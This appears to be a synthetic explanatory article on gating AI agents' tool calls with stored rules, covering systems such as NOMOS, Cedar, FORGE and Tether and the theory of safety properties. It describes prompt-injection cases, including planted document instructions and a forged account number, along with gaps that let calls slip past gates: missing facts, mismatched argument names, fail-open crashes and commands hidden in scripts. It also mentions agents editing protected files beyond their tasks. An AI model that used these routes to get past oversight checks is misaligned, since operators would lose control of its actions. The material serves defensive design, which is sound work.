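# Gating an autonomous system's actions by machine-readable rules

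## What it means to gate actions by stored rules

An autonomous system chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. It may be a planner that moves a warehouse robot, or a language model that changes airline bookings. One way to restrain such a system is to write its limits as rules that a program can evaluate. A component called the gate then compares each proposed action with the rules before the action takes effect, and allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another.

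The design has five parts. A *proposer* chooses which action to try. In most recent work it is a large language model (LLM) that can call software functions, known as tools. The *rule store* holds the machine-readable rules and is separate from the proposer. The *fact store* holds the information the gate treats as true when it decides, such as a customer's fare class. The *gate* reads both stores and gives a verdict, and an *effector* carries out the actions the gate allows. For a software agent, the effector is usually an ordinary function that writes to a database. Each rule depends on a *predicate*, a condition that is true or false of the action, its arguments and the current facts.

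### One action through the parts

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline service desk for testing language agents, with 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and six tools that change the database. The agent works under a written policy that includes the rule "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The policy also warns that the booking software does not check this rule, so the agent has to check it before calling the tool. The successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), keeps both the rule and the warning.

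*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) includes a simulated customer named Ivan Rossi, who holds a basic-economy reservation for three passengers from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami and wants a nonstop flight on the same day. The proposer looks up the reservation, finds a nonstop and proposes a call to the tool `update_reservation_flights`. Without a gate, the call succeeds, because the tool accepts any well-formed request, and the database changes without an error. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call this a silent policy violation, because neither the tool nor the agent's report shows the operator that anything went wrong.

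Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a gate for this same airline and a compiler that turns its written policy into rules. Each rule is a record with five fields:

r = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

The rule for the basic-economy line has the identifier AIR-AUTO-FBD-03 and the type FORBIDDEN. It guards the tool `update_reservation_flights` with the predicate `cabin_is_basic_economy`, and its clause is the policy sentence word for word. The agent's earlier lookup put Rossi's cabin class into the fact store. When the proposer calls the tool, the gate intercepts the call, finds the rule, and evaluates the predicate as true for Rossi's reservation. The tool doesn't run, and the proposer receives an error that names the rule and its clause, so it can plan again. The decision takes microseconds and needs no call to a language model.

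In NOMOS, only tool results and the customer's own messages can add to the fact store, so the verdict stays the same even if a hostile text convinces the model that a supervisor has waived the rule. The gate is weaker when facts are missing. A FORBIDDEN rule blocks a call while its predicate holds, so if the gate has no cabin class on record, the call passes. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer PRECONDITION rules for clauses about consent and authorization. These block a call until the predicate holds, for example until the customer has agreed to the change, so a missing fact leads to a refusal.

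After the block, the agent can still offer to cancel and rebook, which is the solution Yao and colleagues illustrate. The policy also lets basic-economy passengers change cabin as long as their flights stay the same, and Rossi is willing to pay for an upgrade. Of the three models in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, GPT-5 and a Mistral model treated an upgrade to economy as making the flight change permissible, while Kimi-K2-Thinking treated the restriction as still in force. With a gate, whoever writes the predicate decides the question, perhaps without noticing, by choosing which cabin class it checks. If it checks the current class, the flight change passes once the upgrade is on record, but if it checks the class at booking, the change stays blocked.

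Yu and colleagues report that their basic-economy rule blocks more than its policy clause forbids. This is probably because none of the benchmark's six writing tools handles cabin changes alone. Upgrades have to go through `update_reservation_flights`, as flight changes do, and the rule blocks both. Blocking an action that the policy permits is a *false block*. The opposite error, allowing an action that the policy forbids, is a *miss*.

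### Origins

The idea of a checker that stands between a program and its effects comes from computer security. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though any of them might be hostile and able to run their own programs. The study proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of authorized kinds of access. A table adapted from Graham and Denning shows the permissions, with users and programs in the rows and the things they may reach in the columns.

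Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Security engineers now usually give four requirements, under the acronym NEAT: non-bypassable, evaluable, always invoked and tamper-proof. "Evaluable" corresponds to Anderson's third requirement, and "non-bypassable" makes explicit that there must be no other route to the protected resource. Anderson's requirements were strict enough to rule out systems then on sale. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system suspended its memory checks while it acted on a user's behalf. The whole operating system could not count as the monitor either, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse.

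The same requirements apply to the airline agent. If the model also has a direct login to the reservations database, it can bypass the gate, and if it can edit the rule file, the gate is not tamper-proof. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorizing agents' tool calls, lets the agent call the execution interface but does not let it change the policy, register values or issue approvals. Some current designs also check the state an action would produce. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends a tool call, computes the resulting state, tests it against the policy, and then commits or discards the change.

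All these requirements concern whether the rules are applied, not whether they are the right rules. *Agenra* states that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy, and that a compromised directory can supply a wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly.

The practice of storing rules separately owes more to business software. Since the early 1990s, companies have sold rule engines that keep conditions such as loan criteria outside the main program, so that business staff can edit them without rewriting the program. A rule engine typically draws conclusions or starts further steps. A gate also keeps if-then rules in a separate store, but uses them only to decide whether a proposed action may go ahead.

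### Prompts, training, filters and judges

An agent is usually given a policy in its prompt, the text the model reads before it acts. Yao and colleagues measured the effect of this by removing the airline policy from the prompt. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's only from 10.8% to 9.6%. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison shows that a prompted rule changes behaviour only to the extent that the model uses it, and the weaker model hardly did. Yu and colleagues later tested a 26-billion-parameter model with the policy in its prompt. Of the 353 calls it made that changed the airline database, 66.3% violated the policy, or 36.8% on a laxer reading of the confirmation rule. Stronger models seem to do better. When Reddy and colleagues put four gates around GPT-4o mini, the gates blocked something in 83 of 250 runs. With GPT-5.2 they did so in 43,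 though some of those blocks were mistaken.

Training changes the model that proposes actions. Developers can train it to rank the operator's instructions above text from third parties, which helps against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document the agent reads. Yu and colleagues cite Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained this way, against which attacks succeed 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo, a standard test of such attacks. With training alone, nothing downstream stops a successful attack, because the tool runs whatever the model calls. However, training can still guide the model in cases for which nobody wrote a rule, whereas a gate without an applicable rule can only fall back on its default.

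Output filters inspect text. Llama Guard, for instance, classifies prompts and responses against a list of harms. Such a filter would pass a polite message telling Rossi that the new flight is booked, even if the booking broke the rules. A gate on tool calls, in turn, cannot enforce the airline's ban on subjective recommendations, because the agent can make one without calling a tool.

An LLM judge comes closest to a gate, since it too can examine a call before the tool runs. But unlike a fixed predicate, it may give different verdicts when the call and the facts are the same. It is also slower. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard, a published system of this kind, their version lengthened the average simulation by 74%.

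They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 calls, from the airline and a similar retail shop, that a hand-written set of fixed rules had already scored. When given the clauses those rules encode, the model disagreed with the rules on 77 calls. In 30 of these, the model was wrong according to the records. For example, it treated bookings made 23 hours earlier as outside a 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 depended on interpretation, mainly whether one "yes" from the customer covers several changes. Three were misses by the fixed rules, and one stayed unresolved. When given the whole policy, the model also flagged 14 calls under clauses that the fixed rules didn't encode. The researchers chose a sample with many violations, so these counts don't give an error rate for ordinary traffic. They suggest that the model was less reliable than the fixed rules on dates and records, but better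 able to notice parts of the policy that the rules left out.

### What a rule store can contain

NOMOS rules can only stop things. Other formats hold a good deal more. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a structured file with ten sections that accompanies a deployed agent. Its control rules name a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect, and the effect is to allow, to deny or to require escalation to a human. The example for a bank's payments agent includes these rules:

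| Effect | Condition on a payment |
|---|---|
| Allow | identity check passed, risk score below 0.70, device trust at least 0.5, no sanctions match, amount at most 2,000, payee not new |
| Escalate | risk score 0.70 or more, or new payee and amount at least 1,000, or device trust below 0.5, or location mismatch, or a borderline score when screening the payee |
| Deny | identity check not passed, or sanctions match, or account flagged as a money mule's, or failed tamper check |

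A payment of 500 to a new payee, with every other field clean, matches none of the three rules, so the gate needs a default for such cases. This is commonly default deny, which blocks anything no rule expressly permits. A customer with a high risk score who has also failed the identity check matches two of the rules, so the gate also needs an order of precedence. Mavračić supplies a validator, but the checks it lists concern form, such as whether a card's expiry date falls after its start date, and none detects gaps or overlaps between rules.

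A card also holds obligations, which are duties to act. The payments agent must record the customer's consent and tell the customer about fees and limits. Rules can specify the evidence that must accompany a decision, such as the risk score and the result of the identity check, and the bank keeps those logs for 90 days. Exceptions include an approver, a justification and an expiry. In a medical example, a remote clinic can override a triage rule for 12 hours if two people approve.

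Mavračić describes two ways of applying a card. In the first, a gateway between the agent and its tools evaluates the rules, which makes this arrangement a gate. In the second, the agent reads its own card and checks itself, so the system that proposes the actions also applies the rules, much as it does when they are in a prompt. Translating cards into established policy languages that an enforcement engine can run remains future work.

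*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes an Intent Specification with four layers. The objective layer states the agent's goals and measurable success conditions. The constraint layer lists forbidden or high-risk actions, the policy layer holds ethical and domain rules such as consent requirements, and the verification layer sets cost, time or resource thresholds that trigger extra scrutiny. Most checking happens after the agent has acted. Each tool call produces a signed receipt, and separate audit programs compare the log of receipts with the specification. If they find a deviation, the system can demand an explanation from the agent, pause it or cut off its tools. The system refuses a call immediately only if the call is to an undeclared tool or avoids the signing step.

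Gupta reports an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a violation. The paper gives the false alarm rate as under 7% in one place and 9% in another, so its figures are somewhat uncertain. Even if they are accurate, the system is more a monitor than a gate, because Rossi's booking would already have changed by the time an audit program raised the alarm.

Gupta separates objectives from constraints. An objective is what the system is meant to achieve or maintain, such as serving the airline's customers within the terms of their fares, and it can be met more or less well. A constraint rules out certain actions, whatever they would achieve. A gate that allows and blocks actions can enforce constraints, but it cannot supply the action that serves the customer. An agent that refused every request would never break the basic-economy rule, but it would fail every benchmark task that required action,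 because Yao and colleagues compare the final database with the one correct outcome.

### What advocates claim for the design

Reddy and colleagues stress the benefit of predictable refusals. The gate blocks a known forbidden change every time the rule applies, however the customer phrases the request and whatever the model infers. The refusal is predictable to someone who knows the stored rule and the recorded facts. But a customer knows only the published policy, and one who had read the airline's would expect a cabin upgrade to go through. The claim of predictability therefore needs testing against the written policy as well as the code.

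A second claim is that stored rules make decisions auditable. When NOMOS blocks an action, it names the rule and quotes its clause, and a Policy Card ties each decision to a rule identifier and the evidence behind it. With either, a reviewer can reconstruct why a payment was blocked. But a record of blocks omits any forbidden call that matched no rule. To find those calls, an auditor needs a standard other than the stored rules, which is why Yu and colleagues scored their gate with a separate, hand-written set.

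The third is that operators can change an agent's behaviour without retraining the model. Gupta says they can do this by updating the specification, which the audit programs then reload. With a gate, a new rule applies from the next call after it loads. Showing that the edited rules are still consistent with each other, and that the agent can still do its work under them, requires different evidence. Gupta's experiments measure how long it takes to detect and repair violations but don't include any rule changes, so only the architecture supports the claim here.

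## How a gate reaches a decision

The gate checked Ivan Rossi's flight change against one rule and needed one fact to apply it. Most rule stores hold many rules, some that allow an action and some that forbid it, so a gate needs a fixed procedure for combining them. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has a short one. Its documentation gives the example of a user named Jane, who asks to view a photo that belongs to Kevin.

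The application first turns the request into typed data with four parts: a principal (the user Jane), an action (`viewPhoto`), a resource (the photo `vacation.jpg`) and a context record, which is empty here. It then supplies the facts that Kevin owns the photo, that the photo is tagged "Private" and "Work", and that Jane belongs to a group of Kevin's friends. The engine evaluates every policy against the request, and each evaluation returns true, false or an error.

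| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Permit Jane to do anything with this photo | true |
| Permit Kevin's friends to view his photos tagged "Holiday" | false |
| Forbid anyone but the owner to view photos tagged "Private" | true |
| Permit owners to update tags | false |

The engine then combines the results. If any forbid policy is true, the verdict is Deny. Otherwise, if any permit policy is true, the verdict is Allow. If no policy is true, the verdict is Deny, which makes Cedar a default-deny language. Jane's request fails because the ban on private photos overrides her personal permission. Along with the verdict, the engine returns the policy that decided it and any errors. AWS has proved with automated reasoning that the order in which the engine evaluates the policies makes no difference.

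The same procedure can check an agent's tool calls. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service in which a gateway intercepts traffic between agents and tools and evaluates each request against Cedar policies. Policy conditions can refer to the call's arguments and the user's access token, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. One AWS sample policy lets a user named "refund-agent" process only refunds below $500.

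Other gates use different data but follow much the same steps. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, AgenticRei, that reduces each call to a subject, an action and a resource. The agent's software checks the call against the tool's declared format beforehand, so the gate never has to interpret the model's prose. The four gates that Reddy and colleagues tested read the tool's name, its arguments and the current database. They run in sequence, and the first rejection stops the call. Their order can change which reason the agent receives for a rejection, but not whether the call goes through.

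AgenticRei also logs each decision with the rule that matched and a hash of the loaded rules, a short code that identifies their exact version, so a reviewer can tell which rules were in force at the time. However, the log records attribute names but not their values, so a reviewer cannot fully reproduce the decision from it.

### Where the facts come from

A gate's decision depends on the facts as much as on the rules. Yu and colleagues accept facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, because otherwise anyone who could influence the agent's statements could unlock its permissions.

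These two sources can establish different things. Users are the authority on what they want and whether they consent. They are less reliable on whether they qualify for a refund, and Reddy and colleagues list acting on an unverified customer claim among the silent violations. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, separate the two sources in their rules for the same simulated airline. Their system, FORGE, takes the reason for a cancellation from the conversation, and the cabin class and booking time from the reservation that the agent has retrieved. A customer who booked by accident cannot get a cancellation by calling it a change of plans, unless the reservation qualifies. The separation is incomplete, though, because travel insurance covers cancellation for illness, and the rule relies on the customer's account of the illness.

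Gates differ in how long a customer's consent lasts. In NOMOS, the system of Yu and colleagues, a confirmation expires once the gate admits one change to the database. If that change fails and the agent tries again, the customer has to approve again. FORGE's airline rules accept a "yes" anywhere in the customer's earlier messages, whichever reservation it concerned, so approval of one change could let a different one through. Its retail rules carry over an earlier confirmation only if it concerned the same order and the agent's proposal matches the new call.

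Tool results are hard to classify because an attacker may have written their contents. In one banking task from the AgentDojo benchmark, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and the attacker plants a different account number in that file. The NOMOS rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history, so it blocks both the attacker's account and the genuine one, since both numbers appear only in the file. The gate can identify where an account number came from, but not which of two numbers from the same file is correct.

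FORGE makes a similar distinction for each argument of a call. It treats a value as *anchored* if it comes from the user's request, a record the operator maintains, or another trusted source. For more sensitive arguments, a stricter predicate accepts only values from the user or the operator's records. FORGE's policy engine itself verifies the requester's identity separately, by checking the certificate, token or key, so that a compromised agent program cannot simply name a more privileged user.

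### Missing facts

If the record had no cabin class, the basic-economy prohibition would let Rossi's call pass, but a precondition would block it. The table shows the full pattern for a predicate *p*.

| Fact store | Prohibition (block if *p*) | Precondition (block unless *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| *p* is true | block | allow |
| *p* is false | allow | block |
| nothing about *p* | allow | block |

The last two rows are the same in each column because these gates treat whatever they cannot establish as false, which logicians call the closed-world assumption. A rule's author can often make the gate block an action when a fact is missing by rewording a prohibition as a precondition, such as "block unless the record shows a fare that allows changes".

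The gap can also open when a rule and a tool use different names for the same argument. NOMOS has a predicate that tests whether a payment's recipient is unknown by reading an argument called `recipient`. If the tool's argument has another name, the predicate finds nothing and returns false, so the prohibition never takes effect. Yu and colleagues added a check that replaces such a predicate with a broader one, which reads any argument that names a target. In AgentDojo's Slack tests, this cut the attacks that executed from 15 in 105 to none. It also cut the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the broader predicate refuses many harmless targets too.

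Palumbo and colleagues found the same weakness in a rule that inspects every destination of an outgoing message. A message with an empty destination field has no destinations to inspect, so it passes. They added a second rule that blocks messages whose destination is missing. Another remedy is to make the agent collect the missing fact before it acts. FORGE blocks the cancellation of a reservation that the agent hasn't looked up, and one of Reddy and colleagues' four gates blocks changes to any record that the agent hasn't read in the current session.

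Cedar, by contrast, returns an error instead of false when a condition refers to a missing attribute, and the engine leaves that policy out of the decision. Suppose Kevin's photo had no tags attribute. The ban on viewing private photos would produce an error and be left out, Jane's personal permission would still apply, and the verdict would change from Deny to Allow. Default deny would not prevent this, because it takes effect only when no permission applies.

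### When the gate itself fails

A gate can also crash, time out or lose its connection to the rule store. The gate *fails open* if the action is then allowed and *fails closed* if the action is blocked. Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open. If a gate raises an exception, the surrounding program records the error and lets the call proceed, so that a bug in the gate does not create new false blocks. AgenticRei fails closed and denies the action by default if there is an exception, a timeout or a missing rule.

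The choice between failing open and failing closed reflects what each group wanted from its gate. Reddy and colleagues measured how often an agent finished airline tasks correctly in a simulation without an attacker, and a faulty gate that blocked everything would have ruined the measurement. Failing open is riskier where hostile text can influence a call's arguments, because an input that crashes the gate also gets past it. Failing closed reduces availability. If AgenticRei's policy engine goes down, every agent that depends on it stops acting.

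Cedar's designers considered denying every request whenever any policy produced an error. They rejected this because an application that worked with 100 policies could suddenly refuse everything when someone added a faulty 101st. Cedar instead skips the faulty policy, which makes the system stricter if the policy was a permission and more lenient if it was a prohibition. The response lists the errors, so an application can refuse a request whenever a policy has failed, but its developers have to write that step themselves.

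Operators can also switch enforcement off. AWS's service has a log-only mode, in which the engine evaluates and records each decision but doesn't apply it, so the gate monitors actions without blocking them. This is useful for trying out new rules.

### Commands whose text hides their effects

A call to `update_reservation_flights` shows in its name and arguments what it will do, but a shell command often does not. Running `python report.py` might print a table or send a password file to a stranger, depending on what the script contains. Rules that check only the text of the command are therefore easy to bypass. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' case studies, the gate detects an attempt to publish code by looking for `git push` in the command, but those words would not appear in a command that ran a script to do the same push.

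*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that runs each command first and then decides whether to keep its effects. The command runs in a temporary layer over the file system, so its changes leave the real files alone. A tracing program records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open, read or write something. A local proxy holds any outgoing network request until the gate has decided. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether copies the changes to the real system; otherwise, it discards them.

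Tether translates the traced system calls into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy, delete and upload, before deciding. It tracks which files each process has read. When a process that has read one file writes to another, Tether records a copy. When a process prints to the screen, Tether records a read of every file that may have contributed to that output, because the agent sees the output. The translation is cautious. If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes unrelated data to `b.txt`, Tether still records a copy.

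The rules then refer to labels. In the authors' policy, confidentiality has four levels, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and a second scale separates trusted from untrusted data. The gate stores a label σ for each file and network address, and a label *T* for whatever the agent has read so far. Each abstract action updates them. Writing ⊔ for the stricter of two labels, the main updates are:

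- read file *r*: *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*r*)
- write to file *r*: σ(*r*) becomes σ(*r*) ⊔ *T*
- copy file *s* to *d*: σ(*d*) becomes σ(*s*) ⊔ the label of *d*'s folder

In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, and Tether allows it because the report is Public. The agent then copies a Sensitive inventory of servers over the report. Tether allows the copy too, but the report's label becomes Sensitive. When the agent repeats the first command exactly, Tether blocks it. Using temporary files in between would not avoid the block, because each copy passes the label along. Copying does not raise *T*, because the contents never reach the agent's text, so the agent can still upload other Public files.

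Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and the definitions that they reason about are the ones that run. They proved four properties that hold for any set of labels:

- Adding a more permissive rule to a policy never cancels a denial by an existing rule.
- If one policy requires another, nothing in the first can allow what the second denies.
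- The order of the rules does not affect the verdict.
- A denied action leaves the labels and the agent's privileges as they were.

They also proved seven guarantees for the 24-rule policy in their experiments. The guarantees cover any starting state and any number of steps. For example, an agent that starts without Secret data never reads any, and an agent that has read Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data cannot raise its own privileges. A language model drafted these proofs, and Lean checked them.

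The proofs all concern abstract actions, not the translation of system calls into those actions, where an omission would leave a label too low and let a forbidden upload pass. The researchers tested the translation by generating chains of file operations, carrying them out in many ways, and comparing Tether's labels with the correct ones. These tests, along with trials in which an agent tried to evade the gate, exposed several gaps, including a failure to follow hard links, which give one file a second name. Such testing cannot rule out further errors.

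To measure false blocks, the researchers replayed recorded runs in which agents had carried out legitimate tasks. Tether blocked something in 5 of 218 runs (2.3%) on MonitoringBenchHonest, a set of system administration tasks, and in 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) on LinuxArena, which simulates software work on live services. In 50 of these 74 runs, the agent had edited a protected file such as `/etc/passwd` although the task did not ask for it, and in 7 it had contacted a host that the task did not list. The policy forbids these actions, so only the other 17 runs, about 1% of all runs, come close to being false blocks. In these, a command such as a search through the whole disk had incidentally opened secret files, and Tether treated those files as read by the agent.

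Two features of the test probably make the result look better than it is. The researchers refined the policy against benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too much, so unfamiliar tasks might produce more false blocks. They also counted only runs in which Tether can model every action, which excludes those with background processes or database queries. Tether can refuse such actions at the boundary, but then an agent that needs a database couldn't work. Tracing also cannot reveal intent, so if the agent may edit a source file, Tether cannot distinguish a repair from sabotage.

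A simpler approach is to have the agent write scripts in a small language that has no system access of its own. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* presents Rex, which runs such scripts. A script can reach the machine only through operations that Rex provides, and Rex checks each operation against a Cedar policy when the script calls it. Rex therefore doesn't need to infer a script's effects, but the agent can't run ordinary programs freely, as it can under Tether.

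### Permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations

The rules described so far either allow or forbid actions. Joshi and colleagues argue that organizations need more than this, and base AgenticRei on Rei, an older policy language with four kinds of rule. A *permission* allows an action under stated conditions, and a *prohibition* forbids one. An *obligation* requires somebody to do something, often by a deadline. A *dispensation* releases somebody from an obligation, which makes it acceptable not to act.

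Their example of a payments agent uses all four. A prohibition stops the agent from making high-value payments by itself. A permission allows such a payment if the agent presents an approval credential from the treasury. The permission carries an obligation to file a currency transaction report with the US authorities within 15 days. A dispensation removes that obligation if the other party belongs to a class that the law exempts.

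AgenticRei attaches obligations to permissions, so an obligation arises only when the gate allows the action. The gate registers the obligation and its deadline before the agent receives the result of its call, and adds a reminder to that result. If the deadline passes without a report, the system alerts someone. The gate registers obligations reliably, but filing the report still depends on the agent because the gate cannot make it act.

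A gate can't force an agent to perform a duty, but it can block later actions until the agent does. Palumbo and colleagues wanted a coding agent to run a security scanner regularly. Their gate adds up the size of all edits since the last successful scan and blocks further edits once the total passes 1,000 lines. This works only when the agent needs to do something else after the duty. It doesn't work for a report due 15 days after the agent's last payment, because there is no later action to block.

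### When rules conflict

Once a store contains both permissions and prohibitions, some requests will match both. Joshi and colleagues illustrate their solution with a company that bans the export of regulated datasets. A second rule permits the export if the agent holds a credential from the company's compliance authority, the only issuer the rule accepts. A third rule gives the permission priority over the ban. Joshi and colleagues call a rule about other rules a *meta-policy*. The table shows how the gate treats four requests.

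| Export request | Matching rules | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| regulated dataset, no credential | ban | block |
| regulated dataset, credential from another issuer | ban | block |
| regulated dataset, credential from the compliance authority | ban and permission | allow, because the permission has priority |
| unregulated dataset | none | block by default |

In the second case, the gate discards the credential before evaluating any rule, because the policy does not trust the issuer. Joshi and colleagues do not discuss the last case, but it follows from their rules. The permission covers only regulated datasets, so harmless data stays inside the company unless someone adds a rule for it. Default deny often has this effect, which a policy author can easily overlook when thinking about the dangerous cases. The prototype also has a practical weakness, since it compares the issuer's name but does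 not yet verify the credential's signature.

The same two rules would give a different result in Cedar. A prohibition always wins there, so even an agent with the right credential could not export the data. Joshi and colleagues conclude that engines of this type cannot express their policy, which seems too strong if only the verdicts matter. Cedar conditions can contain an `unless` clause, like the one that exempts the owner from the ban in the photo example. A policy author could get the same verdicts for regulated data by forbidding its export unless the agent's token comes from the compliance authority, and adding a permission to export.

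The real difference is that whoever wants an exception in Cedar must edit the ban itself, whereas in AgenticRei a separate rule can override it. A higher authority in AgenticRei can also control who may set priorities, which suits organizations in which several departments issue rules. Cedar's designers chose their approach so that a reader can understand a prohibition without knowing any of the permissions, present or future. With priorities, a ban that looks absolute may have an exception in another file. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei lacks a tool for checking a set of rules for conflicts before use, which matters more when any rule might override another.

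Tether falls between the two. A policy can *require* another policy, whose denials then always apply, or *grant* another policy's permissions, which apply only where no local rule matches. This lets several authors contribute, but no exception can override a matching denial.

The main alternative to Cedar in industry is Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent (OPA). Joshi and colleagues report that design guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends both for agents. They find that Rego, like Cedar, has no built-in obligations, so an author who wants one must write a separate rule that checks whether the required step has happened, and connect the two by hand. Rego also doesn't let one rule declare its priority over another. By their account, OPA settles conflicts outside the language, by the order in which it loads its policies, whereas Cedar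 fixes the outcome within the language, so a reader can predict it from the policy text alone.

Joshi and colleagues also object that Rego and Cedar need a list of every resource type that a rule covers. AgenticRei can ban reading protected health information as a class. If someone later adds genetic test results to that class, the ban covers them with no change to the rule. They warn that in Rego or Cedar, a new type stays unprotected until somebody updates the list. This overstates the danger for Cedar, which denies by default, so an unlisted type is exposed only if some permission already covers it. Cedar can also test whether a resource belongs to a group. Someone still has to classify the new records correctly in both AgenticRei and Cedar.

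Cedar is further along in use with agents than AgenticRei, which is still a prototype. Cedar's current guide describes version 4.5, and AWS reports that the language has joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts widely used open-source infrastructure. In its basic form, Cedar evaluates each request without considering what the agent did before. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that in August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension whose rules can depend on earlier tool calls. AWS's service for agents already supports Dogwood.

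### Rules over an agent's history

Whether an action is acceptable often depends on what happened before it. An email to an outside address may be harmless if the agent has read only public documents, but may be a leak if the agent has just opened a confidential file. Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE to address this problem. It records every message, tool call and tool result as an event, and links each event to any later one it may have influenced.

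In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarize a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an attacker. The agent reads the document, then opens a confidential file, and finally tries to send an email to an outside address. FORGE's policy is in Datalog, a logic language that originated in database research. The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and":

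```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first line marks the supplier's document as tainted. The second passes the mark to every event that depends on a tainted one, directly or through other events. Two similar rules, not shown here, do the same for confidential data. The email depends on both the document and the confidential file, so it carries both marks, and the last line blocks it. If the agent had read only the document, the email would have gone out.

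The second line refers to itself, so one rule can cover a chain of any length. Sistla and colleagues criticize Dogwood because its rules can follow data only through a fixed number of steps. Despite the recursion, Datalog always reaches an answer, because it works on a finite set of facts. In FORGE's airline tests, the gate took a median of 0.19 milliseconds to reach a decision with 32 agents running at once. If a denial and a permission both apply, the denial overrides the permission, as in Cedar. If neither applies, the gate uses the default the operator has chosen.

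FORGE can also state the basic-economy rule more precisely than NOMOS does. Its rule blocks a call to `update_reservation_flights` only if the cabin on record is basic economy and the call changes the flights. A customer can therefore move to a better cabin on the same flights, which removes the false block that Yu and colleagues reported. Both systems use the same tool, and the improvement comes entirely from a second predicate that compares the new flights with the old.

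FORGE has no access to the language model's internals, so its event record treats each message the model writes as dependent on everything in the conversation it was given. Once the agent reads one untrusted document, all its later actions count as tainted. A policy that forbids every consequential action in that state is safe, but it also blocks a lot of legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues therefore wrote a second policy that checks where each argument came from, and agents completed considerably more tasks under it in their tests.

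This kind of logic cannot check some conditions. In another case study, an assistant may tell a manager when its user is free but must not reveal why. No event or argument shows whether a reply reveals a medical appointment, so the Datalog rule calls a language model to read the reply. The gate is then as inconsistent as an LLM judge, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that if the model missed a disclosure, the user's privacy would be breached. They use a fixed condition instead where one is available, such as a vice president's recorded approval before the agent shares project data with a client.

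FORGE's guarantee depends on every relevant action passing through the gate and on the recorded events describing what happened. The second condition can fail when several tasks run at once. The gate normally waits until all earlier events are recorded before it decides. But if a single software function starts parallel tasks internally, some of their messages may arrive too late. A prohibition that depends on one of those messages would then not be triggered, and the gate would allow the action.

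## Which rules a gate can enforce

A gate can get an agent to run a security scan by refusing further edits until it does, but cannot make the agent file a report due in 15 days. The theory of runtime enforcement explains the difference and shows which requirements a gate can guarantee.

### Traces and bad prefixes

The theory treats a run of a system as a *trace*, the sequence of its actions. A trace may end or go on forever, and any initial part of it is a *prefix*. A policy divides traces into those that comply and those that don't. A *bad prefix* is a finite prefix whose every continuation violates the policy. If a policy forbids sending messages after reading a file, then "read file, send message" is a bad prefix, because no later action can undo the sending.

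A policy is a *safety property* if every violating trace has a bad prefix. Let P be the set of compliant traces:

x ∉ P ⟹ for some n, no continuation of the first n actions of x is in P

A policy is a *liveness property* if every finite sequence of actions has at least one compliant continuation. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a liveness property because the confirmation may still come after any finite wait. Adding a time limit can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Nobody waits forever for the printer" is a liveness property, but "nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the printer" is a safety property, because nothing that happens later can undo a 61-second wait.

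A few policies depend on more than one trace. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, but a gate can check only the run that happens. Designers usually enforce a stricter policy instead, which rules out leaks along with some harmless behaviour. For example, FORGE bans outgoing email that depends on both untrusted and confidential material.

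A gate is *sound* if the trace that takes effect always complies, whatever the proposer tries, so a sound gate has no misses. It is *transparent* if it leaves every compliant trace unchanged, so it has no false blocks. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that blocks everything is sound for any policy that permits inaction, and a gate that allows everything is transparent. The hard question is which policies a gate can enforce while being both sound and transparent.

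### Monitors that can only stop a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

A monitor can observe only the past of one run. Suppose a prefix of a run violates the policy but could be extended into a compliant run. If the monitor lets the program reach that point, the program may stop there, leaving the violation in place. If the monitor terminates the program earlier, it also prevents the compliant continuations. A policy that a monitor can enforce must therefore have no such prefixes. The monitor must also reject each violating run after finitely many steps. Together, these conditions make the policy a safety property.

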